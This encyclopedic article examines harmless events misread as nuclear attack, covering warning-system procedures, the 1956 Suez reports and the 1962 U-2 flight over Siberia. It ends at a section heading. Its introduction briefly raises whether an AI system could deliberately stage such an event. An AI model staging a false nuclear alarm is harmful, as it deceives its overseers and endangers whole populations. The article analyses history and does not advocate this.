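# Harmless third-party events misread as nuclear attack

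## How a warning system turns a signal into an alarm

States that own nuclear weapons watch constantly for a nuclear attack, and several times they have detected something real but harmless. During the Suez crisis of 1956, there were reports of Soviet aircraft on the move. In October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia during the Cuban missile crisis. Other cases involved a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, a moonrise and a solar storm. In each case somebody mistook the event for part of an attack, or could easily have done so. None led to a nuclear launch, but it is harder to say how close some of them came, because later retellings have added a good deal to what the documents show. These cases also bear on the newer question of whether an AI system could set up such an event on purpose.

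An early warning system consists of the radars, satellites, intelligence reports and staffs that detect a possible attack and tell leaders about it. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, counted only two full-scale systems for detecting ballistic missiles, the American and the Russian; other nuclear states were still building theirs. A false alarm is any warning of an attack that is not taking place, whatever the cause. The term "benign event" is narrower and means a real event, other than an attack, that a sensor or an observer detected.

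### From detection to decision

In 2011 US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, issued an instruction that divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Hayes (2026) quotes the instruction at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Detection means picking a missile launch or a nuclear explosion out of background noise such as the aurora and solar glare.

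Satellites with infrared sensors normally detect a missile first, by the heat of its burning rocket motor. Ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators after a run of false alarms, explains that other things in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface give off similar infrared signals. It adds that sensors must be sensitive enough to miss no launch, but that a very sensitive system overwhelms its operators with irrelevant detections. According to the 2011 instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero. Commanders have accepted more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning,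 a standard that Hayes doubts real warnings often meet.

Discrimination is the step at which the system either rules out a benign event or keeps treating it as a possible attack. Computers compare the event's heat signature with those the satellites recorded from earlier missiles, and they project its flight path. Early in a flight, the data fit many possible impact points. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, calls this range a threat fan. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one missile's threat fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a conference on the threat and ended it five minutes later, once they had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Union's own Pacific coast. This account comes from a White House memo in the collection of the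 National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

Staff can also check a signal against launches and objects they already know about. The Russian system uses a catalogue of objects in space, which Ryabikhin credits with reducing false alarms. The American instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches into types. One type is for sounding rockets, which are small research rockets that carry instruments up and fall back, and their detection by warning sensors is classed as possible but not expected. Such lists don't help staff identify a rocket that nobody has told them about.

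The two countries differ in how much of this work people do. Hart and Goldwater found that trained officers judged the data at every step in the American system of 1980. In the Russian system, according to Ryabikhin, an algorithm raises the threat level automatically. The operator reports the warning over a separate channel and can argue there that the warning is an error and should go no further.

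American officers then confer. The commander on duty at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters for warning, contacts the sensor sites, while the Pentagon's command centre links the main command posts by telephone. In 1980 there were three kinds of conference:

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers to look at a detection.
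- A threat assessment conference added senior commanders, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and set off first steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference brought in the president.

Hart and Goldwater counted far fewer conferences at each higher level. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 of the second kind. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and by October 1980 nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Nobody outside the military has comparable figures for today, but Hayes cites six to twenty missile launches detected in one uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the American warning satellites.

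The Soviet chain in 1983 was similar. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, it ran from the duty officer at the satellite control centre to his supervisors at warning headquarters, then to the General Staff, and finally to the Soviet leader. Today the Russian president would learn of an attack and respond to it using the Cheget, a "nuclear briefcase" that links him to the military command. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one too. Permission to use nuclear weapons requires codes from at least two of the three, according to Ryabikhin, whereas an American president can give it alone.

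### The minutes available

A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked out how the American side would use that time.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens on the American side |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that North America is under threat: none, medium or high |
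| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options for response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
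| 20–27 | Crews check the order, and land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Blair's timeline leaves the president at most seven minutes to think. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The order of events matters as much as the total time, because the president is on the line and has heard the options for a nuclear response before any radar has confirmed what the satellite detected.

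Missiles from submarines can arrive much sooner, because a submarine can fire from close to the enemy's coast. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, estimated that American submarine missiles could reach targets in Russia in about 15 minutes or less. Russian submarines did not patrol near the American coast, so their missiles would need about 25 minutes. In the 1960s, an American radar network gave three to seven minutes of warning of a launch from waters off North America.

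Geography also gives Russia less time to check a warning. In most of the attacks Podvig modelled, the United States would have reports from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might have nothing from any sensor until about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation from a second source only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. Podvig concluded that Russian forces in peacetime could not and did not count on firing before the warheads arrived. Soviet planners are thought to have assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, when they would have had time to raise readiness. Russia has since launched new satellites. *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, lists four that may be working as of January 2026 and suggests that reliable detection would probably take ten.

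### Two-sensor confirmation and launch on warning

Two-sensor confirmation, which specialists call dual phenomenology, requires an attack to appear on two kinds of sensors that use different physics, usually satellites and radar. Glare that resembles the heat of a rocket motor does not also produce a radar echo of an object on a missile's path, so one stray effect should not trigger both sensors. Hart and Goldwater called this arrangement a fundamental feature of the American system, and Podvig describes the Russian system as having the same two layers.

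A heat sensor and a radar can together confirm that something is flying, but not that it carries a warhead, because any real rocket burns hot and reflects radar waves, whoever fired it and whatever it carries. To judge whether it carries a warhead, officers need the flight path, the number of missiles and some idea of why anyone would be attacking.

The rule matters most to a state that may fire before it has been hit. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. It appeals to states with missiles in fixed silos, which are easy targets, because it lets them fire the missiles before they are destroyed. Radars that gave fifteen minutes' notice made a rudimentary version possible in the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive, and warning satellites made it more robust in the early 1970s. American war plans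 incorporated it under Presidents Carter and Reagan, as a National Security Archive collection (2019) documents. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, planners allow at least five minutes to launch the missiles, which leaves 25 minutes to detect and assess the attack, tell the president and decide.

Podvig objects that this arithmetic shapes every earlier step. Procedures have to favour a quick response, and leaders have little to go on except sensor reports. If a report is wrong or misread, the procedures still push towards a launch.

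Lewis and Chatham House use "launch under attack" to mean different things. Lewis's usage matches launch on warning as defined above, because the missiles leave before the enemy's warheads land. Chatham House uses the phrase for a posture that allows a longer wait before launch. It believes the Soviet Union held this posture in 1983, which left an estimated eight to fifteen minutes for checks.

A state can instead wait for actual explosions. Research rockets, aircraft and moonrises cannot produce nuclear explosions, so a state that waits has very little to fear from benign events, but it may lose its silos and leaders. The United States has sensors in space that detect nuclear explosions, and the 2011 instruction requires an assessment of each explosion. The Soviet Union addressed the danger of losing its leaders with Perimeter, a reserve command system of the 1980s. The National Security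 Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes it as able to send launch orders under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions combined with lost contact with the leadership.

### Four sources of false alarm

Equipment failure can also cause a false alarm. On 3 and 6 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip put 2s in place of zeros in the routine messages that NORAD sent to other command posts, and screens showed hundreds of missiles. According to the Defense Department, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, took less than two minutes to order crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors had registered nothing and the numbers on the screens followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts.

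Exercise or test data can get into the live system. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, and ten fighters took off before it became clear that the sensors had detected no launches. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* explains that software simulating an attack had passed from a computer test into the live display, and nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened.

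Someone could also forge a signal when nothing is in the air, by breaking into a computer or communications link and inserting data that imitate an attack.

A benign event differs from all of these because the sensor has worked correctly. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon tracked a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the warning system reported it as a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. He later wrote that the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes" (*Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

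Comparing the screens with the sensors exposed the errors of November 1979 and June 1980. It would not have helped Odom, because the radar had detected a real object. Podvig argues that when a warning is false or misread, the command system takes the same steps as in a real attack, which makes this kind of accident the hardest for people to recognise. Alarms caused by real objects are not rare among serious alarms. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences, and real objects caused two of them, the rocket body and the Soviet training launch of March 1980. The GAO adds a fifth conference, for 6 June 1980, which makes the count two out of five.

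### Who counts as a third party

A benign third-party event is a harmless event caused by a state, organisation or person other than the two opposing nuclear powers. The well-known cases fit this label unevenly. The Norwegian rocket fits best, because a country other than the United States or Russia launched it for research. The Suez reports involved allies and client states, but also wildlife. Strictly speaking, the U-2 and the Soviet training launches of 1980 do not fit, because they belonged to one of the two rivals. Alarms set off by the moon or the sun do not fit either, because no state, organisation or person caused them.

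In each of these cases, something real happened that was not an attack. Who was responsible for it still matters in practice, because a government can notify others before it launches a rocket, but a pilot cannot give advance notice of getting lost.

The cases also span a shift from warning of bombers to warning of missiles. In 1956 there were no missile-warning radars or satellites. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes an American system of the early 1950s that watched for bombers and had advanced little since the Second World War. The Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radars along the northern edge of the continent, was virtually complete only by 1960. Work on missile warning began in earnest after the intercontinental missile appeared in 1957. The Soviet Union put its first missile-warning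 radars into service in 1970, and Podvig found that the Soviet idea of combining radars and satellites to allow launch on warning dates from about 1972.

Bombers are slower than missiles. Even in Blair's modern timeline, American bombers that take off from home begin their strikes eight to twelve hours after the first Russian launch. So an officer in 1956 had more time than his successors. But much of his warning came from intelligence reports, and if he doubted a report of Soviet aircraft, he had no satellite to check it against, only other reports from the same crisis.

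## Reports of Soviet aircraft during the Suez crisis, 1956

In the first week of November 1956, Western officers had to follow crises in Egypt and Hungary at the same time. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal in July, and Britain, France and Israel had secretly agreed to attack Egypt. Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, British aircraft started bombing Egypt two days later, and British and French troops landed on 5 November. In Hungary, Soviet forces attacked on 4 November to put down an uprising and fought the rebels for three days.

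On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, also sent letters to Britain, France, Israel and the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had dictated them, according to *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), a study of both sides' nuclear forces during the crisis. In the letters to London and Paris, Bulganin asked how they would fare against stronger states with "all types of modern destructive weapons", and mentioned rockets. He wrote to President Eisenhower proposing that Soviet and American forces act together to stop the fighting in Egypt. The American embassy in Moscow telegraphed that letter to Washington, where it arrived at 2.03 p.m., according to *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*, part of the State Department's published record of American diplomacy.

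Soviet bombers were a more serious threat than the rockets. CIA analysts estimated that the new Soviet missile had a range of 800 nautical miles, too short to reach Britain or France unless Soviet troops first moved it into Eastern Europe. Maloney counts at least 1,300 Soviet Tu-4 bombers, which resembled the American B-29, and 300 Tu-16 jet bombers. He adds that one bomber division in Ukraine was standing by with nuclear weapons, unknown to American intelligence. American analysts were aware that the Soviet Union had moved 60 medium bombers to bases in Hungary, Poland and East Germany in August, a deployment large enough that they briefed Eisenhower on it. A duty officer who heard reports of Soviet aircraft movements that November therefore had good reason to take them seriously.

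### The four reports and where the story comes from

In the usual telling, four reports arrived together on the night of 5 November, and each later turned out to have an innocent explanation:

- Unidentified aircraft were flying over Turkey, and the Turkish air force had gone on alert. The aircraft were really a flock of swans on a radar screen.
- A hundred Soviet MiG-15 fighters were over Syria. They were really a much smaller escort for Syria's president, who was coming home from a visit to Moscow.
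- Someone had shot down a British Canberra bomber over Syria. It had really come down because of mechanical trouble.
- The Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles, one of the Turkish straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. It was really on a long-scheduled exercise.

The story goes back at least to 1983, when Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, published *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay he later adapted from the book, he describes the headquarters of the American command in Europe receiving a flash message about the aircraft over Turkey, with the other reports close behind. Bracken argues that people took the reports to be related because they came in at the same time, and that a bigger warning system will produce more such coincidences because it picks up more events over a wider area.

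Bracken also writes that General Andrew Goodpaster "reportedly" worried that these events could set NATO's war plan in motion. That plan then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Goodpaster was Eisenhower's staff secretary and wrote up several of the president's meetings that week, so he was well placed to know what worried the White House. But Bracken reports Goodpaster's remark second-hand and concedes that the White House reaction "is not fully known".

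Later writers dropped that caution. In the 1990s Alan Phillips, a doctor who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, put the story first in a list of mishaps. In an early version of the list, on the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's website, the reports go to the American military headquarters in Europe, as they do in Bracken, but in the revised version of April 2002, *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, they go to NORAD.

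NORAD cannot have received these reports, because the United States and Canada did not set it up until 1957. The Continental Air Defense Command was responsible for American air defense in November 1956, and reports from Turkey and Syria would have gone first to commanders in Europe anyway. Phillips gives no reason for the change, which looks like a mistake and may be how NORAD got into the story. In The Week's *7 close calls in the nuclear age*, NORAD receives warnings that point to a large-scale Soviet attack. In *a series of misinterpretations*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, one general's reported worry has become a claim that NORAD "almost triggered nuclear strikes".

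### The Canberra

The loss of the Canberra is the easiest of the four reports to check. The innocent explanation is wrong, and Syrian pilots did shoot the aircraft down. *Canberra Down!* (Nicolle, 2003) reconstructs the flight using the British pilot's recollections and interviews with Egyptian officers, one of whom had planned the interception.

The aircraft was a photo-reconnaissance Canberra flying from Cyprus. On the morning of 6 November, another Canberra had gone to photograph Syrian airfields, but found its targets covered by cloud and returned with Syrian fighters in pursuit. Headquarters in Cyprus insisted on a second attempt the same day. Flight Lieutenant Bernard Hunter took off at 12.30 with a navigator and a third man, who was to watch behind the aircraft through a periscope.

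Syria had no air defence radar. Police on the coast and the frontiers telephoned when they saw a strange aircraft, and a controller worked out its course and speed from the sequence of calls. By the time a fighter took off, the intruder had usually gone. But the British tended to fly the same route, so Tahir Zaki, the Egyptian air attaché in Damascus, planned an ambush. Syrian pilots in Meteor jets would hide in the low cloud near Damascus until a call came that the Canberra had passed Homs, then climb out to attack. Hunter was flying his Canberra under the cloud, at 10,000 to 12,000 feet, when he reached clear sky. The Meteors set one engine on fire. Hunter and the lookout ejected and landed just inside Lebanon, but the navigator died.

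Maloney gives the same account in brief, but he takes it from *Wings Over Suez*, which Nicolle co-wrote, so the two aren't independent sources. The evidence is still good, because men on both sides of the fight describe the same attack. Nobody involved mentions mechanical failure. That explanation would have been easy to believe because the squadron had a bad record of fuel leaks, or it may have started as a cover story. Hunter and the lookout told their questioners that they had been studying the weather and had got lost. The mechanical explanation has also become milder with repetition. Bracken writes that mechanical difficulty "downed" the aircraft, Phillips that mechanical problems forced it down, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung that it made an emergency landing.

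The report that a Canberra had been shot down was true, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it. Bracken explains that only Soviet MiGs could reach a high-flying Canberra, so the loss looked like the work of Soviet fighters. However, Hunter's Canberra was flying low, and the Meteor that shot it down was a British aircraft sold to Syria. British sources at the time still blamed MiG-15s flown by Soviet or Czech instructors. Nicolle attributes this partly to an assumption that no Arab pilot could have shot down a British aircraft.

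The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, already had the same suspicion. On 30 October, Egyptian MiGs had intercepted British Canberras over the canal and damaged one of them. Eden thought the interception was brilliant work, and wrote in his memoirs, "Maybe the pilots of another nation were flying MiGs that dawn." A week after the interception, he gave Eisenhower his own report of Russian planes.

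The date of the loss also casts doubt on the popular version. Hunter took off around midday on 6 November, so nobody can have reported his loss the night before, and Nicolle knows of no other British or French aircraft that enemy fighters brought down during the war. American intelligence seems to have recorded the loss a day later. According to Maloney, the CIA's daily bulletin of 7 November carried reports that MiG-15s had shot down two British Canberras. The Syrians also thought they had hit two. So at most three of the four reports can have arrived together on the 5th, unless someone passed on a false report of a lost Canberra the day before a real loss.

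### The hundred MiGs

The report of a hundred MiGs was false and seems to have grown out of an earlier rumour. The American embassy in Damascus had passed on reports that Soviet MiGs were arriving at secret airstrips in the Syrian desert, and another report put the number at "not more than 123". Nicolle now finds such numbers ridiculous, but notes that they worried British headquarters in Cyprus. A figure of about a hundred was already circulating, although it referred to deliveries and not to aircraft in the air.

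British intelligence made matters worse by assuming that missing aircraft had escaped. Syria had bought its first MiG-15s in 1955, but the Soviet bloc shipped them to Egypt for assembly, and many were still there when the war began. British and French fighters destroyed most of the assembled ones on the ground on 1 November. The analysts nevertheless believed that twenty Syrian MiGs, twenty Egyptian MiGs and twenty Egyptian bombers had escaped, apparently because those aircraft no longer appeared in reconnaissance photographs. By Nicolle's count, the aircraft that escaped were four Syrian two-seat trainers, which Czech instructors flew to Syria, and a few Egyptian aircraft.

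This makes the presidential escort seem doubtful too. Syria had no pilots qualified to fly the MiG-15, so an escort of MiGs over Syria could only have been a handful of aircraft with foreign crews. If the escort was made up of Meteors, somebody got both the type and the number of aircraft wrong. President Shukri al-Quwatli did visit Moscow. *Two Squadrons and their Pilots* (Even, 2016), a study based largely on Israeli military intelligence files, places the closing talks there on 2 November, so he could have been flying home at about the right time.

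Those talks make the false report more understandable. The Syrians asked for two Soviet air force squadrons, with their pilots. In the second week of November, Israeli intelligence judged that Soviet fighters and bombers might soon fly in with their own crews. The Soviet leaders had no such plan. By one Egyptian account, Khrushchev answered the Syrian president's pleas for Egypt with "But what can we do?", and Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, explained why an army could not get there. Moscow eventually refused to send combat crews but agreed to supply MiG-17s, which began to arrive by sea in December, unassembled and with instructors only. The Syrians wanted to paint some of them in Egyptian colours so that foreign observers would take them for aircraft that had escaped the bombing of Egypt.

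The MiG rumour and the Canberra report were also connected. British and French aircraft were photographing Syrian airfields partly to find out whether the MiGs were there. When Syrian pilots shot down one of these aircraft, a Canberra, the British blamed MiGs. The two reports were not independent, so anyone who took the loss as fresh evidence of Soviet air power in Syria was counting the same rumour twice.

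Before the war, the Americans had given the British and French photographs of the Canal Zone taken by U-2s flying from Turkey. On 6 November, shortly before sunset, the Syrians sent up a Meteor after another intruder. The pilot, Syria's future president Hafiz al-Asad, found nothing and crashed on landing in the dark. Nicolle thinks the intruder may have been a U-2, since the CIA was also searching for the hundred MiGs.

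### Swans and the straits

Bracken is the only source for the swans, apart from later retellings. Maloney used the CIA's daily bulletins for those weeks and mentions neither swans nor a Turkish alert on 5 November, although part of the bulletin for the 7th is still secret. He describes a Turkish alert almost two weeks later. After a failed coup in Syria, Turkey cancelled leave, moved armour to the border and put its whole air force on standby, and Turkish jets flew over Syria to look for Soviet aircraft. Later accounts may have misdated this alert to the first week of November, but there is no direct evidence of this.

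Radars do detect birds, so the story could be true. But Bracken says the Turks reported jets, and mistaking swans for jets would be odd because a jet crosses a radar screen at around ten times the speed of a swan. Bracken also opens with a similar story, in which a flock of Canadian geese supposedly set off the Distant Early Warning Line in the 1950s, and he describes that one as part of "the lore of the nuclear age". Without a Turkish or American record of the night, it is safer to call the swan story unconfirmed than false.

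There was a real unidentified aircraft in the area, but it was over Cyprus. British air defence crews there tracked a large jet and inferred that it was Soviet because it seemed to outperform the MiG-15 and the Il-28, a Soviet light bomber, but they could not work out what it was doing. An American U-2 would be an obvious candidate, which would make the supposed Soviet intruder an ally's aircraft, but according to Maloney, *Wings Over Suez* discounts that possibility. Nobody has identified the aircraft since.

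The Soviet fleet would have had to pass through the Dardanelles, which run through Turkish territory. A 1936 treaty obliges the Black Sea states to notify Turkey before they send warships through the straits. Turkey denied that the Soviet Union had requested passage, and the CIA reported the denial in its bulletin of 10 November. Maloney is not quite consistent on this point, because he writes elsewhere that there were "no more demands" to pass naval forces through after the crisis, which suggests there had been some before.

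American officials thought the fleet might leave the Black Sea. On 9 November the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told members of Congress that Moscow was ready to make a show of force with its ships there. He was judging what the Soviet Union might do, but the same expectation could have led to a report that the ships were already in the straits. The exercise in Bracken's account may well have taken place. If the ships stayed in the Black Sea, though, the exercise would explain why they had left port but not why they were reported in the Dardanelles. That report was most likely false.

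### What Eisenhower and his commanders did

On the afternoon of 5 November, Eisenhower met a small group of officials to discuss the Soviet letters. He feared that the Soviet Union might act recklessly because its position in Eastern Europe was collapsing. He compared the mood in Moscow to Hitler's last days and said there was "nothing more dangerous than a dictatorship in this state of mind". His advisers were calmer. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Moscow, did not expect the Soviet Union to start a world war deliberately and thought the letters' nuclear language might be meant for effect. The next day's intelligence estimate also concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a general war.

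On 6 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, brought Eisenhower a list of thirteen precautions. They wanted to raise the alert level of the Continental Air Defense Command, send two aircraft carriers to sea with nuclear weapons, send out the anti-submarine forces and warn every command. They also wanted to move Strategic Air Command's tankers to forward bases. The tankers refuelled the bombers in flight, so moving them forward was one of the steps needed before an attack on the Soviet Union. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the bomber force, had asked on 31 October to disperse the tankers, but the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, had refused.

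Eisenhower again rejected the tanker proposal. Maloney says this was the only proposal he refused, while the State Department's editors add that he postponed a decision on recalling everyone from leave. No minutes of the meeting have been found at the Eisenhower Library. Maloney thinks Eisenhower was keeping the tankers in reserve, because moving any part of the bomber force would have sent Khrushchev a signal.

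The order sent that day called for "special vigilance" and added that this was "not intended to extend to a general alerting". The Joint Chiefs attributed the order to the Soviet notes, which suggested to them a very disturbed situation in Moscow. The passages that Maloney quotes contain nothing about aircraft over Turkey, fighters over Syria or ships in the straits. If the four reports had frightened Washington on the night of the 5th, one would expect some trace of them in the order of the 6th.

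The popular version omits the most alarming report that certainly reached Eisenhower. The State Department's *Referral of the Middle East Item to the U.N. General Assembly* records that he and Eden spoke by telephone three times on the morning of 7 November. According to an American memorandum of the same day, Eden stressed the Russian threat and NATO's involvement, and said he had information that "two unmistakably Russian planes" had attacked British air facilities.

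No other evidence of such an attack has appeared. Maloney suggests that the claim may have come from the incidents involving the Canberra and the jet over Cyprus, which is plausible because British officers had blamed Soviet aircraft or crews for both. The only record of Eden's wording is a note of Eisenhower's talk with his acting secretary of state, so Eden may have put the claim less firmly. Nothing suggests that he invented the rumour he was passing on, but it suited him to believe it and to state it strongly. The United States had refused to back the invasion, and a Soviet attack on British forces would have made that refusal very hard to keep up.

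On the same day, the Joint Chiefs sent LeMay a message entitled "Improve State of Readiness". Maloney found the title in a list of top secret documents, but the text is not available. He suggests that the message may have been prompted by Eden's call or by the analysis that Dulles presented at the White House. The second explanation is weaker, because Dulles gave that briefing two days after the message. Also on 7 November, Twining told his commander in Europe to use "extreme caution" in raising readiness, for fear of alarming other governments. When the National Security Council met the next morning, the first item was Europe's oil supply, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council*.

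### How near this came to nuclear use

On this evidence, the reports of 5 November did not bring nuclear war close. The president had a day to consult his ambassador, intelligence analysts and generals, and he then refused the one proposal that would have moved the bomber force closer to an attack. Only the Canberra report certainly described a real event, and it dates from the following day. The traceable parts of the episode came from an embassy's informants, telephone calls from policemen, and photographs in which some aircraft were missing, although Bracken presents it as an early example of electronic warning systems creating their own momentum.

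The weapons also took time to get ready, because in 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, still held the bombs' nuclear cores and had to hand them over before a bomber could carry a working weapon. Maloney concludes that the force was not on a "hair trigger" and that LeMay could not have started a war even if he had wanted to.

American nuclear forces did become much more active later in November. On 14 November the Joint Chiefs, with the defence secretary's agreement, raised Strategic Air Command's readiness and sent its tankers to Labrador, Newfoundland and Greenland. On 19 and 20 November, American and Canadian listening posts tracked more than twenty Soviet aircraft, probably bombers, flying from Moscow towards the North Pole. On 29 November, 72 American B-47 bombers took off for the Arctic. About half carried nuclear weapons, although Maloney believes the hydrogen bombs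 among them had no cores.

Maloney argues that each side was deliberately signalling to the other. The sequence of flights fits this argument, but he infers Soviet intentions from the timing and found nothing about them in Khrushchev's memoirs. Either way, the problem differed from the one in the popular story, because these aircraft were real and analysts identified them more or less correctly but could not tell why they were flying.

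The article takes its title from George McFarland, who served in Strategic Air Command. He remembered standing in a control room during the Suez crisis while symbols for bombers and tankers moved across a huge map. In 1999 he said it was like "a hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back", and he believed that much of the world would end within hours if the order came. He also remembered tankers flying out to distant bases. Eisenhower had refused that move on 6 November, so McFarland was probably remembering the middle of the month, after the Joint Chiefs had approved it.

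A false report of an attack could have led to the release of nuclear weapons to the American armed forces. Under an agreement that Eisenhower approved in 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission could hand over bombs and cores without higher approval if a senior commander declared a "Defense Emergency". One ground for declaring it was a major communist attack on American or allied forces overseas, confirmed by the commander or a higher authority. Two planes over a British airfield would hardly have counted as a major attack, and the armed forces would still have needed the president's permission to use the weapons. But Eden's story described Soviet action against allied forces, and a commander might well have accepted a prime minister's word as confirmation.

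## The U-2 that strayed over Siberia during the Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Six years after Suez, the roles were reversed, and Soviet officers had to decide what an intruding American aircraft meant. On 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he ordered a naval blockade. Two days later, Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, the alert level one step short of nuclear war. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts the command's strength that day at 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment. On Saturday 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby of the US Air Force flew a U-2 into Soviet airspace by mistake and stayed there for about an hour and a half.

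The flight is much better documented than the Suez reports. Dobbs (2008), a *Washington Post* reporter, reconstructed it from the pilot's unpublished journals, interviews with other U-2 pilots and headquarters staff, and two route charts he found in American archives. There is far less evidence of how Soviet officers interpreted the plane.

### The flight to the Pole and into Chukotka

Maultsby's mission was to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Both countries were still testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and U-2s flew from Eielson Air Force Base, near Fairbanks, Alaska, to the North Pole to sample clouds that had drifted there from the Soviet test site at Novaya Zemlya, catching particles on filter paper. By the time Maultsby left, 42 such flights had left Eielson that month and only six had found anything radioactive, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course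 U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. The missions were so routine that nobody at Strategic Air Command's headquarters had thought of suspending them during the crisis.

He took off at midnight in Alaska, which was 4 a.m. in Washington, and was due to land seven hours and fifty minutes later. After an hour he passed Barter Island, on Alaska's northern coast, where he left behind the last radio beacon and the rescue plane that had accompanied him. From there he steered by the stars, using a sextant to check their positions against cards from navigators that showed where particular stars should be at particular times. He could not rely on a magnetic compass because the needle pulls downwards near the Pole.

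About halfway to the Pole, the aurora borealis made it hard for the pilot to tell one star from another. He thought his last few fixes were "highly suspect" but held his course. Where he thought the Pole was, he turned left through 90 degrees and then right through 270, to fly back along the same track. This would take him home only if he had been on the right track. Every direction from the Pole is south, and a heading about 40 degrees off leads to the Chukotka Peninsula, in the far north-east of Siberia, instead of to Alaska.

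Soviet radar operators detected Maultsby as he approached. Documents that the National Security Archive (2008) published with Dobbs's research show MiG fighters taking off from Pevek, on the northern coast of Chukotka, at 11.56 a.m. Washington time. Maultsby crossed the coast about three minutes later, more than a thousand miles off course. More MiGs from Anadyr, in the south of the peninsula, tried to intercept him at 12.29. The fighters could climb to about 60,000 feet, but he was at 70,000. Those from Pevek kept pace beneath him for 300 miles before they had to leave to refuel.

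Maultsby knew only that he was lost. The rescue plane fired flares every five minutes, but he saw none of them. When its crew asked him to name a star, he reported Orion about 15 degrees left of his plane's nose, and they told him to steer 10 degrees left. Then an unfamiliar speaker used his correct call sign and told him to steer 30 degrees right. The same speaker later told him to turn right again, which would have taken him deeper into Siberia. Maultsby challenged the speaker with a code that a genuine American operator would have known, and got no answer.

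Lieutenant Fred Okimoto, the navigator who had plotted the route, used the sunrise to work out roughly where Maultsby was. Dawn was breaking at Eielson, but Maultsby could not see it, so he had to be hundreds of miles further west. If he turned left until Orion, which was in the south, was off his right wingtip, he would be flying east. Radio contact was fading by then. Maultsby was 300 miles inside the Soviet Union, and he finally understood where he was when he picked up balalaika music from an ordinary Russian station. He turned until the signal was directly behind him.

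The pilot carried fuel for nine hours and forty minutes. At 1.28 p.m. in Washington, with twelve minutes of fuel left, he shut down the engine over the Bering Strait to save the rest for an emergency. The U-2 has long, narrow wings like a sailplane's, and it stayed at 70,000 feet for at least ten minutes before it began to sink. Without the engine, the cabin lost heat and pressure. His suit inflated and his visor fogged, so he licked it clear to read the instruments. Two American fighters met him near the Alaskan coast. At 2.25 p.m., after ten hours and twenty-five minutes in the air, he landed and slid to a stop in the snow at Kotzebue, beside a radar station just above the Arctic Circle.

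### The fighters and their missiles

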